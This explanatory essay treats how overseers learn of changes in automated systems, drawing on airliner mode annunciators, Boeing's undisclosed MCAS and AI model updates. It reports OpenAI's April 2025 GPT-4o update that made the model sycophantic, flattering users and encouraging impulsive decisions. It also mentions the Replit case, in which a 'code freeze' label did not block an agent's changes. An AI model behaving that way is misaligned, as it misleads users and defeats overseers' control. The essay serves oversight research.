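An automatic downgrade may be a reasonable compromise if it leaves a lasting record and the agent's permissions are reconsidered too. An overseer may have allowed Fable 5 to edit production code because of its record on similar work. If Opus 4.8 takes over with the same permissions, it can edit that code because of Fable 5's record rather than its own. But a person should have to request any increase in permissions, because it lets the agent do things that may be impossible to undo.

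On the API, the person who turns on fallback may never see a switch happen. For example, a hospital's software team can turn on fallback once for everyone who uses its assistant. The team has then commanded every later switch, but a nurse using the assistant has not, and will know about a switch only if the team's software displays it.

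## Displays that help operators follow the machine

The hospital's software team could show the nurse the name of the model that is answering. Airliners have had similar displays for decades, but pilots often miss what they show.

The mode annunciator is a row of short labels at the top of the primary flight display, the screen where pilots read their airspeed, attitude and altitude. Green labels name the modes controlling the aircraft. White labels name modes that are armed, meaning they will take over when some condition is met, such as the aircraft reaching a set altitude. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, turning, and climbing or descending. On Boeing aircraft, a green box appears briefly around a label that has changed. Even so, Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30% to 40% of these changes.

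In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett had 12 airline pilots fly simulated landing approaches by setting an angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter engaged vertical speed mode instead, making the aircraft descend too fast, as happened at Strasbourg. Ten of the 12 did not detect the high descent rate until the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path.

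### Looking at a label without understanding it

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements of 20 pilots to find out where monitoring breaks down. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the setup. Ten captains and ten first officers, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made an hour-long flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that did not move. During the flight, the researchers changed the pilots' instructions in ways that took the automation out of its planned mode. They also put false labels on the annunciator to see whether any of the pilots noticed.

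The pilots looked at basic readings such as airspeed far more than at the mode labels. They often missed automatic mode changes and often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged.

Operators can look at a mode label without understanding what it means. In one event, the aircraft was cruising in a mode labeled "VNAV ALT", which would keep it level when the time came to descend. To start down as planned, it had to be in "VNAV PTH". Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that only four of the 20 pilots made sure it was in the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked directly at the wrong label and done nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

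A more eye-catching label might have helped the pilots who never looked, but it is less clear whether it would have helped the nine who did. They may have read "VNAV" and skipped the three letters after it, or read the whole label without knowing what it meant for the descent. Mumaw and Billman consider both explanations possible, and add that a pilot can look at a display while thinking about something else. Making changes easier to notice will not necessarily make them easier to understand, so experiments need to measure noticing and understanding separately.

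### Cues a pilot can feel

A vibration on the wrist can alert a pilot who is looking at something else. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes an experiment in which Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested this on 21 flight instructors in a simulator. A third got only visual cues when the automation changed, a third got only wrist vibrations, and the rest got both.

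The instructors with only visual cues noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. The vibration also cut response times from about five seconds to two for one event, and by about a second for most others.

The 83% is better than Boeing's figures for its own aircraft would suggest, probably in part because the instructors were told to detect mode changes and pilots on ordinary flights are not. The experiment may therefore understate how much a vibration would help when pilots aren't expecting a change. But the instructors averaged just over 600 flight hours, far fewer than most airline pilots.

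Sarter reports in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that wrist vibrations signaling mode changes helped pilots most when they were busiest. The vibrations did not make pilots worse at following the flight path or spotting other traffic. The device buzzed on the inside of the wrist for one kind of mode change and on the outside for another, and pilots confused the two in only seven of 168 cases.

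In a related experiment, Mark Nikolic and Sarter tested two visual cues that pilots could notice from the corner of the eye, a more conspicuous annunciator and a strip of light across the bottom of the screens. Pilots noticed more changes with these cues than with the standard labels, but still missed many. A follow-up study found that such cues are harder to notice against a moving background of similar colors, as on most modern cockpit displays.

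Touch has limits too. Pilots sometimes missed a vibration on an arm they were using to work the controls, and the aircraft's own vibration might mask the signal. More importantly, the device could distinguish only two kinds of change, while an airliner has about 25 modes. A pilot who felt a buzz when "VNAV PTH" changed to "VNAV ALT" would know to look at the annunciator, but would still need to remember that the new mode cancels the descent.

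### Labels that name the behavior

The standard labels are hard to interpret partly because they describe how the automation is controlling the aircraft but not why, so the pilot has to work out the reason. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, "PITCH" and "IDLE" together mean that the aircraft is controlling its speed by raising or lowering its nose while the engines idle. Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, point out that this pair covers more than three different behaviors.

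Two situations during an aircraft's descent call for different responses from the crew. If an air traffic controller keeps the aircraft high for too long, it ends up above its ideal descent path and speeds up to return to it as soon as possible. The crew may then miss an altitude restriction. If the computer has instead calculated a path that is too steep at first, the aircraft holds its speed until the path flattens out. In Feary and colleagues' example, the standard annunciator shows the same labels in both cases, with a target speed of 355 knots in one and 340 in the other. They designed a new annunciator that shows "LATE DESCENT" for the first situation and "DESCENT OVERSPEED" for the second.

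The researchers tested the new annunciator with 27 MD-11 pilots in a simulated flight from Portland to Seattle. One group used the standard annunciator. A second group used the standard annunciator after a lesson of up to two hours on how the aircraft controls its climbs and descents. The third group took the same lesson, illustrated with the new annunciator, and then flew with the new annunciator. The researchers stopped the simulator at eight points to ask the pilots what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next.

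| Share of correct answers | Standard annunciator | Standard annunciator and lesson | New annunciator and lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the annunciator will show next | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| What the aircraft is doing now | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| What the next altitude target will be based on | 64% | 79% | 96% |

The pilots with the new annunciator did best even though they had the least experience on the aircraft. They averaged 604 hours, compared with 1,672 in the group that had neither the lesson nor the new display.

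However, the test favored the pilots with the new display, as Feary and colleagues acknowledge. To predict the next display, these pilots had to choose one descriptive phrase, while the others had to choose two technical labels. The questions about what the aircraft was doing used the same phrases as the new annunciator, and the screens stayed on, so these pilots could read some answers off the screen. That would be an advantage in a real cockpit, where it matters little whether a pilot gets the right answer from memory or from the screen. But it makes the results weaker evidence that the pilots had formed a better mental model. The answers about the altitude target are more convincing, because no phrase on the new display revealed them.

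No group had the new annunciator without the lesson, so the experiment cannot show whether the display would help pilots who had not had the lesson. The lesson alone produced no statistically significant improvement, but there were so few pilots that the test could easily have missed a real one.

### A picture of where the aircraft is going

In the mid-1990s, pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft had a map that showed their route from above, but nothing comparable for climbs and descents, where the automation was most complicated. Vakil (1996) added a side view, described in *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*. A green line showed the path the aircraft would follow if nothing intervened, and a yellow circle marked the point at which the automation would change mode without a command.

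Vakil's display addressed the transition that troubled the 737-300 pilots most. When a pilot selects too fast a climb in vertical speed mode, the aircraft loses speed and eventually switches to another mode, with a shallower climb. The standard display shows the new mode only after the switch. Vakil's display used the loss of speed to predict when the switch would happen, and drew the shallower climb that would follow.

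Eight airline pilots watched a series of short simulated flights while an experimenter flew. They also kept a drifting bar centered, to give them something like a normal workload. When they thought something had gone wrong, they pressed a button and explained the problem. Each pilot went through seven kinds of problem both with and without the side view, mixed with uneventful flights so that they would not expect trouble every time.

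| Problem | Effect of the side view |
|---|---|
| Climb too steep, so the aircraft slows and changes mode | Reported 60.6 seconds earlier |
| Descent too steep, so the aircraft speeds up and changes mode | Reported 40.3 seconds earlier |
| Radio beam for the landing approach fails | Reported 17.2 seconds earlier, but on weaker statistical evidence |
| Unexpected tailwind pushes the aircraft off its descent path | No significant difference |
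| Aircraft pitches up after the flaps come down too early | No significant difference |
| Aircraft descends through its target altitude | No significant difference |
| The other pilot enters the wrong altitude | No significant difference |

For the steep climb and descent, pilots typically reported the problem before the aircraft changed mode. Some used the side view to tell air traffic control how far they would miss an altitude restriction by. The side view made little difference when another instrument showed the problem clearly. For example, pilots watched the altitude reading to catch the aircraft descending through its target altitude.

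The tailwind result is a reason not to expect too much of the side view. The display predicted an uncommanded mode change in that case too, but only one pilot appeared to use the prediction. Vakil suggests that the other pilots had too little experience with the descent mode involved.

Pilots also explained the problems somewhat better with the side view in Vakil's combined results for all seven. When the aircraft suddenly pitched up, they reacted no faster, because the movement was obvious on the main display. But with the side view, more of them realized that the aircraft was climbing toward an altitude the other pilot had entered in case they had to abandon the landing.

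The participants were volunteers who may have been especially interested in new cockpit technology, and they only had to monitor the flight. The predictions also depended on conditions staying roughly the same. An autopilot follows fixed rules and an aircraft moves according to known physics, so such a forecast is usually accurate for the next minute or two.

### Redesigning the automation itself

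Even with a better display, pilots still have some 25 modes to learn. In FlightGlobal, Guy Norris reports Honeywell's view that the functionality of a flight management system (FMS) is what makes it hard to use, and quotes the company as saying "it is not the interface which makes an FMS difficult to use". At the time, Honeywell was demonstrating a concept in which pilots would enter a controller's instruction more or less as they heard it.

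Boeing researchers designed a system from scratch. According to Rosenkrans, it needed only seven modes for the whole flight, including the approach and landing. Its labels described what the aircraft was doing, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", and a line on the display previewed the effect of a new target before the pilot committed to it. Mumaw, Boorman and Prada reported an experimental evaluation of Boeing's interface in 2006. Mumaw (2021) reviewed earlier redesigns in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* and concluded that a handful of them had removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. Mumaw had worked on Boeing's redesign, so the judgment is informed but not independent.

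In *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, Hutchins proposed replacing the row of mode labels with pictures. Pilots would select a mode by touching its icon, and modes that behave differently would look different. Hutchins argued that people compare shapes quickly and reliably but need effort to translate a code such as "VNAV ALT" into a flight path. A working prototype went into a NASA simulator. The argument fits the eye-tracking results, but only a comparison with the standard labels could show whether icons work better.

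Mumaw's own proposal, the interpreter display, is more modest. It is called Plan B because the better plan, redesigning the interface, had not happened. Airlines could add the display to existing aircraft as an extra screen, without altering the automation or its controls. It would use simple graphics to show what the automatic flight system is doing and what it will do next. This would address the first and last of the questions that Wiener heard in the cockpit. Mumaw describes some initial evaluation of the display.

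### Why airliners kept the old labels

Mumaw wrote in 2021 that interfaces on the newest airliners had changed little, despite three decades of research into their flaws, and gave economic reasons. One is that a new interface could keep two models from sharing a type rating, the qualification a pilot needs to fly a particular type of aircraft. When models share a rating, an airline can move pilots between them with little extra training. A new interface would also cost money to teach, and a manufacturer could not be sure that regulators would certify it.

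Commercial pressure shaped these cockpits from the start. FlightGlobal reports that Jean-Pierre Daniel, who worked on the Airbus A310 cockpit, remembered overpowering pressure from airlines to automate so that unions would have no plausible argument for keeping a flight engineer.

Mumaw's explanation is convincing but incomplete, because keeping a familiar interface can also be good for safety. While an airline replaced its fleet, its pilots might fly with the old labels one day and the new ones the next. Such differences caused trouble for the 737-300 pilots, who had to deal with three versions of the same software. The experiments were also small, and Vakil, Feary and colleagues, and Sklar and Sarter all ran theirs in simulators. A manufacturer could reasonably have asked for more evidence before replacing a display that thousands of pilots knew.

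In 2000, Mumaw, then at Boeing, argued that a new interface could improve safety only if it went into aircraft already in production, because airliners stay in service for so long. This would take time, so Boeing focused on better training in the short term.

In 2006, the United States tightened its rules for new autopilot designs. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the new rule, which replaced standards from 1964, requires controls, indications and alerts to minimize crew errors and confusion. Government guidance suggests flashing or boxing a label for about ten seconds when an armed mode takes over. It also suggests a sound when the autopilot is nearing its limits, which specialists call "bark before bite", so that pilots can take control before the autopilot disconnects by itself.

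Airlines mostly asked their pilots to compensate for the display. An industry association urged pilots to scan the annunciator regularly, not only after selecting a mode, because so many changes happen without a pilot's command. Other guidance was to call out every mode change. Some airlines avoided the hardest modes, and Hutchins reports that Southwest put metal covers over the buttons for two of them.

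Reports from 2007 show that crews could still lose track of which mode the aircraft was in. In one that Rosenkrans quotes, turbulence from another aircraft caused a 737-700 to leave the mode that was turning it to an assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed until a controller called, when they were about 70 degrees off course. In another, a first officer cleaning the controls of a DC-9 with a wet wipe accidentally switched the autopilot from holding altitude to climbing. The crew noticed only when an alert sounded 250 feet above their assigned altitude. The alert monitored what the aircraft did, so it didn't depend on anyone understanding the modes.

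### What an AI display would show

Developers of AI products face fewer of these obstacles because they can usually change a screen overnight, without recertifying anything or retraining a workforce. An equivalent display would have to cover the parts of the system that can change during use.

| What the overseer needs to know | What the display could show | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
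| Which model answered | Its name and version beside each answer, with a mark if it is not the one selected | The product's record of where it sent the request |
| Under which settings | Reasoning effort, connected tools and any saved notes used | The product's settings and logs |
| What it can do without asking | For example, "can edit files, cannot delete them" | The permission rules that the software enforces |
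| What is about to change | How soon a smaller model will take over, or a summary will replace the conversation | Usage counters and the length of the conversation |
| What it intends to do next | The next steps of its plan | Text written by the model |

The visible fallback in Fable 5 covers part of the first row. But a model's name is a label like "VNAV ALT", and it helps only an overseer who knows what that model does differently. The diary keepers in Mohanty and colleagues' study always knew which face-recognition model was new, but still formed contradictory theories about how it differed.

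Feary and colleagues' annunciator suggests that displays should describe what the machine will do. For an AI agent, "will run commands without asking" does this better than "Auto-approve on", which only names a setting. Likewise, a user approving a plan would be less likely to start the agent by accident if the button read "Approve and begin editing".

Ordinary software supplies most of the table and can report it exactly, but it can't do the same for the agent's intentions. Vakil's display calculated its green line from the autopilot's rules, whereas a language model's plan is only text that the model may not follow. A display should therefore visibly separate what the software enforces from the agent's stated plan. In the Replit case, a reassuring "code freeze" label would have made matters worse unless the software had blocked changes.

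For some tasks, the product could also preview an action in full. Before an agent reorganizes a folder, for example, ordinary software could list every file that would move. Such a list would be closer to Vakil's green line than a written plan is, provided the software then made exactly the listed moves.

The information also has to appear where the overseer is looking. Pilots select modes on one panel and read the result on another screen, and Mumaw listed this separation as one reason they monitor the automation poorly. A log entry that records a change of model is even further from the view of someone who reads only the agent's answer.

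The cockpit experiments are a good source of ideas for such displays, but they cannot show how much the displays would help people who oversee AI. Mohanty and colleagues' 2025 studies of face recognition cannot show this either, because neither study compared people who could see the model's name with people who could not.

Researchers could test this directly by having overseers supervise a coding agent that switches to a weaker model halfway through a task. One group would get no notice of the switch, a second would see the new model's name, and a third would see the name and the kinds of work the new model does less well. The researchers would record who noticed the switch and, separately, who went on to check the right parts of the code. If the cockpit results carry over, showing only the name should help overseers notice the switch much more than it helps them check the right code.

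### The cost of more indicators

Adding indicators could make oversight worse. Overseers have limited attention, and people who see many unimportant warnings learn to dismiss them, which is known as alarm fatigue. Even an urgent alarm can fail. Mumaw and Billman describe accidents in which disoriented pilots kept pushing the nose down while an alert repeated "terrain, terrain", sometimes for as long as ten seconds.

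The cockpit studies suggest that an added display need not interfere much with operators' work. Pilots who felt vibrations did their other tasks as well as before, and Vakil found no scenario in which the side view clearly hampered pilots. But each experiment added one well-designed display for a short time, so the studies do not show what happens after a year, or when every department has added its own indicator.

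How much an indicator burdens the overseer depends largely on whether it interrupts. Overseers can ignore a model's name beside an answer until they need it, but they have to respond to a pop-up at once. As a rough calculation, suppose that each pop-up takes two minutes of the overseer's time and that a missed change can lead to an hour of rework. Pop-ups then make up for the time they take only if at least one in 30 enables the overseer to prevent that rework. If the possible damage would take 100 hours to repair, one in 3,000 is enough. This calculation leaves out alarm fatigue. Frequent pop-ups do more harm than the loss of two minutes each, because people start to ignore the important ones too.

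By this reasoning, an agent should interrupt the user when it gains the power to delete customer records, or when a weaker model takes over a task with that power. If the model changes while the user is drafting an email, a label is enough.

The timing of an interruption also matters. Sarter cites an experiment by McFarlane that compared several ways of interrupting people. People responded promptly to immediate interruptions but made more errors in the work that was interrupted. They were most accurate on continuous tasks when they could choose when to respond, but they risked responding too late. An agent could reduce that risk by pausing the affected action while it waits for a response and continuing its other work.

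Designers can also make an existing warning more informative instead of adding another. Sarter describes alarms that show whether a failure is possible, probable or certain, which helps busy operators decide whether to stop what they are doing. Some of the best cockpit designs would have given pilots fewer things to read. Feary and colleagues replaced two labels with one, and Boeing's researchers cut the number of modes to seven. The website agent's screen also needed only one new distinction.

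## Telling overseers what changed, and limiting change

A label can show overseers that a different version is running, but someone still has to tell them what that version does differently. Boeing decided not to tell 737 MAX pilots about MCAS, a decision investigators later documented in unusual detail.

### What Boeing left out of the manuals

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and Boeing needed MCAS to make the aircraft handle as certification standards required. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one, so bad readings from that sensor could trigger it repeatedly. This happened on both flights that crashed.

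During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabilizer from 0.55 degrees to 2.5, according to *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a rule proposed by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Boeing also extended MCAS from high altitudes to relatively low altitudes and speeds.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes how pilots came to know nothing about MCAS. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after lectures or computer lessons, without simulator training. In 2013, a group of employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more training and closer scrutiny. Boeing's record of the issue includes the sentence "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost." The group decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe it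 to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also moves the stabilizer. A Boeing employee authorized to act on the FAA's behalf agreed.

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. A few hours later, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and worked only far outside normal flying conditions. The FAA agreed. House investigators could not establish whether anyone had told Forkner about the redesign. If nobody had, the person responsible for informing pilots had an outdated understanding of the system. The project's chief engineer, who approved the redesign, has said he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

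Boeing's lawyers reply that the company never hid MCAS, because employees repeatedly described it by name to regulators and airlines and called it new. This is partly true. A 2014 presentation to Southwest Airlines included two slides about MCAS, although they described the weaker version. But an international panel of regulators found that the FAA received the information in fragments, through groups that weren't in contact with each other.

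Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, gave a different defense. He said manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, not teach them the details of its systems. That principle is sensible, since pilots rely on simplified mental models and a longer manual is harder to use. But the 2013 records give cost and training as the reasons, and MCAS was a detail that changed what a pilot should do.

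### What the crews could not know

On earlier 737s, pilots could stop the automation by pulling back on the control column, but this did not stop MCAS on the MAX. For pilots who moved to the MAX, Boeing had in effect issued an update that made one of their accurate beliefs about the plane false while most of the others stayed true.

MCAS also worked only with the wing flaps retracted. Barshi and colleagues note that the captain of Lion Air flight 610 extended the flaps again soon after MCAS first activated. If the flaps had stayed out, MCAS would not have activated again and the flight could have landed safely. But the flaps were retracted again, and the crew could not have known from anything they had learned why that mattered.

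The same fault had occurred on the same aircraft the day before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized that the stabilizer was moving by itself and told the crew to cut its electrical power with two switches. They reached Jakarta safely without knowing that MCAS existed. An overseer can sometimes manage without an explanation if a general procedure works and somebody thinks of it in time. But the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know that using them had worked.

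After the crash, information reached pilots in stages. Boeing's bulletin of November 6, 2018, and the FAA's emergency directive the next day did not mention MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines on November 10. As late as January 2019, the company argued that leaving MCAS out of the training manuals was justified.

### Disclosure and training after the crashes

Since Congress changed the law in December 2020, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code has required makers of large passenger aircraft to give the FAA details of any system that can change the flight path or speed without a command from the crew. They must also describe the autopilot's modes and how the cockpit announces them, and report any later discovery that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA must make sure that flight manuals explain the systems that can act without a crew command and what to do when one fails.

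A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of an aircraft program. The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot's certificate of any pilot who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a manufacturer's behalf.

Under the FAA's 2024 proposal, a company seeking certification would have three business days to report a design change or discovery that materially altered its earlier disclosures. It would have to report to the FAA itself, not to its own employees acting on the agency's behalf. A Boeing employee in that role had accepted the description of MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, last updated in September 2026, does not include a final version of the rule. Fierce Electronics' *FAA toughens aircraft certification years after deadly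 Boeing Max crashes* reports that the agency has also changed its policy and now treats changes to key flight controls as "major".

The FAA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) required airline pilots to train in a full flight simulator before flying the MAX with its corrected software. The simulators had to run the same software version as the aircraft, and their operators had to check that the trim wheel took a realistic amount of force to turn by hand. Pilots of the previous 737 also got extra training, because the two aircraft had similar warning and trim systems. For private operators, the FAA only recommended the training.

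### What AI developers announce

Users of AI products learn about changes mainly from release notes, the short entries developers post about updates. For a major new model, the developer usually also publishes a system card, a long report on how it tested the model and what it found. Developers use retirement notices to tell customers when an old version will stop working.

Release notes are quick to read but often vague. In February 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API, and told users to expect replies "more measured and grounded in tone". That description helps someone who chats with the model, but a company that uses the model to sort customer complaints cannot tell from it whether any complaints will now be sorted differently.

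System cards contain much more, but few people who supervise a model's work will read one. The passage about Fable 5's hidden safeguard was in a 319-page document. System cards also tend to accompany big launches, so a series of smaller updates can change a model a lot without a new card. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, all under the same name.

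Retirement notices are the most exact of these documents because they give a date and usually name a replacement. But they contain little information about how the change will affect customers' work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

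OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer account of how this happened. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

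| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good results, but no test of sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | People seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off |

OpenAI gave more weight to the tests and the trial than to the experts, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on this fault because people tend to give high ratings to a model that agrees with them. Ratings from many users can reveal a fault that no individual would notice, but only if the fault makes people less satisfied.

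OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes gave too little information. It changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model first. The February 2026 note suggests it now announces changes of style. But a fuller announcement in April 2025 would not have warned anyone about sycophancy, because OpenAI did not know about it. The company could have told users about the new feedback signal, but few users would have guessed its effect.

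### Finding out what changed

Developers of ordinary software can list every line of code that changed between two versions. Comparing the weights of two versions of a language model gives billions of slightly different numbers that don't show which answers will change, so somebody has to look for the differences in behavior.

The most direct method is to give both versions the same requests and compare the answers, as Cacioli did by asking each question ten times. This method finds only differences that the chosen requests bring out. If a new behavior appears in one conversation in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each ChatGPT user in April 2025 had just one conversation a week, the same behavior would have appeared 50,000 times a week.

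A customer can also check whether a model has changed without judging its answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect answers from a commercial service and from a reference copy of the model, then test statistically whether both sets could have come from the same source. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. They applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the version Meta had released. The test is well suited to catching silent updates, but it does not show what changed or whether the change matters to anyone's work.

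Some researchers look inside models to learn what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues gave a model the first few words of unrelated text and compared its internal activity before and after extra training on a narrow subject. The difference was enough to reveal the subject, and adding it to the model's activity made the model write text resembling the training material. Mixing ordinary text into the training largely removed the signal, so the method may work less well on a typical product update, which draws on many kinds of data.

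Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended this kind of comparison to models with different designs. They trained a program to separate the internal activity of two models into patterns both shared and patterns only one had. They did not specify what to look for, and the program found a pattern in a Qwen model linked to agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in an OpenAI model linked to refusing requests for copyrighted text. Someone still has to test how often such a pattern affects the model's answers.

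Methods that look inside a model require its weights, so for commercial models only the developer can use them. The developer can then test what these methods suggest and notify overseers of the results. But OpenAI did not need a new method to check GPT-4o for sycophancy. It had discussed the risk for some time and had research under way on related problems, but its release process did not include a test for it.

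### Do notices improve decisions?

People can read and understand a notice without changing what they do. Wang and Yin's participants knew about the update but did not reliably change how often they followed the AI's advice, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently knew about MCAS.

In 2012, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether pilots trained on MCAS would react fast enough to an unwanted movement of the stabilizer. In a simulator, one test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the results catastrophic. A quicker response took about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that Boeing never adequately resolved such questions. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated the ten-second result, and Boeing has found no record of giving any of them to the FAA.

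The best evidence for notices comes from a study that told some people where an AI fails. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), 225 people worked with an AI to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some also received short descriptions of how well the AI did on particular kinds of cases. These descriptions could make the person and the AI more accurate together, by helping people catch the AI's errors and encouraging them to rely on it where it did well. The AI did not change during the study, so participants did not have to revise outdated beliefs about it.

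The payoffs in Bansal and colleagues' box game show why the content of a notice matters. The table applies these payoffs to the incompatible update described earlier.

| What the user learns | How the user responds | Earnings per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Trusts the same cases as before | $16 |
| "The AI has been updated" | Carries on as before | $16 |
| "The AI has been updated" | Stops using it and does all the work alone | $0 |
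| Which cases now go wrong and which now go right | Trusts the right cases | $34 |

A vague notice can therefore be worse than none if it makes people stop relying on a system that is still mostly right. It does less harm if people can easily check the system's answers instead. The table is based on the assumption that people act perfectly on a specific notice, which real users will not do.

A useful notice would therefore list the kinds of work affected, whether the new version does better or worse on each, and what to check. A phrase like "improved reasoning and reliability" gives overseers none of this information. When a change's effects are uncertain, the developer could list which tasks it tested and which it did not, so that overseers would not mistake silence about a task for reassurance.

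### Keeping a version in place

Overseers have less to learn if the system changes less often. A company that uses a model through an API can often pin its version, so that the model changes only when the company decides. Some model names always refer to the newest version, however, so using one of them does not pin the model. Even when the model is pinned, other parts of the product can still change, including safety filters, connected tools and any memory the product keeps.

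A pinned version eventually expires. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model is retired, and warns that cloud platforms may set different dates. An earlier version of the page, *Model Deprecations*, set the notice period at six months and guaranteed that each model would be available for at least a year from launch.

Sixty days' notice may be too short to learn how a replacement behaves. At the hospital where a doctor uses AI to predict which patients will return within 30 days, staff could run the old and new versions side by side from the day of the notice. But by the deadline, they would know the outcome only for patients discharged in the first 30 days. With 180 days' notice, they could use 150 days of discharges, which would give them five times as many patients. A hospital with good records could also test the new version on past patients,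 provided those patients resemble the ones it sees now.

Developers have a reason to retire models, since every version they keep running takes money and effort. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that retirement also has drawbacks for users who value a particular model and for research. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, which makes it possible to bring one back but does not help a customer whose access has ended.

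People who use a consumer app have less control over which model they use than API customers do. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, it did not change the API, so API customers could keep using models that ChatGPT users could no longer select.

### Releasing changes gradually, or less often

A developer can also release a new version to a few people first. If OpenAI had given the sycophantic GPT-4o to 1% of its users for the first few days, about 5 million people would have been exposed to it instead of 500 million. A staged release limits the harm from a fault that somebody eventually notices, even if earlier tests missed it. It will not help if the developer watches only measures that the fault improves, as happened in OpenAI's trial.

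During a staged release, colleagues overseeing an AI system may be using different versions of it without knowing. Pilots of the 737-300 had this problem with their flight computers. A developer could avoid it by moving everyone in an organization to the new version at the same time and by showing the version on the screen.

Combining several small improvements into one larger update means users have to relearn the system less often. It also carries a risk, as the sycophancy case shows. Changes that arrive together may interact, and it becomes harder to find out which one caused a problem. Ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. A developer could get most of the benefit by adding and testing changes one at a time internally, then releasing them to users together. It would still have to test the final combination, since the GPT-4o update turned out sycophantic even though each part had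 tested well.

After a large update, overseers may need practice as well as a notice. The FAA required airline pilots to experience the MAX's changed behavior in a simulator before flying it, rather than relying on a revised manual. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is to run the old and new versions on the same recent work and show overseers where the answers differ.

For the invoice program described earlier, this would take little time, because the two versions differ on only 20 of every 100 invoices. An overseer who read those 20 would see both the handwritten invoices the program now gets right and the foreign-currency ones it now gets wrong, without knowing how the developer made the change. Reading 20 random invoices would turn up, on average, only two of the new errors.

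Comparing the outputs of two versions works best for short answers to separate cases. Two versions of a coding agent may write different but equally good programs, so nearly every result would differ and somebody would have to decide which differences matter. The comparison would also miss mistakes that both versions make, though an update does not make anyone's beliefs about those mistakes out of date.

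### Who must be told under current rules

Laws on updates differ in what counts as a change worth reporting, and in whether the news ever reaches the person supervising the system.

| Rules | What triggers a notice or new review | Who receives it | What the overseer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft law | A system that acts without a command, or a discovery that materially alters an earlier disclosure | The FAA | A description and procedures in the flight manual |
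| US medical devices with a change control plan | A significant change outside the approved plan | The FDA | Labeling, which should also cover changes made under the plan |
| UN Regulation No. 156 on vehicle software | An update that affects approved features; for drivers, an update sent to the car remotely | The approval authority; the driver | What the update is for and which functions it changes |
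| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | Whoever carries out the new assessment, often the provider itself | Instructions for use, including changes planned in advance |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | A report on the developer's website |

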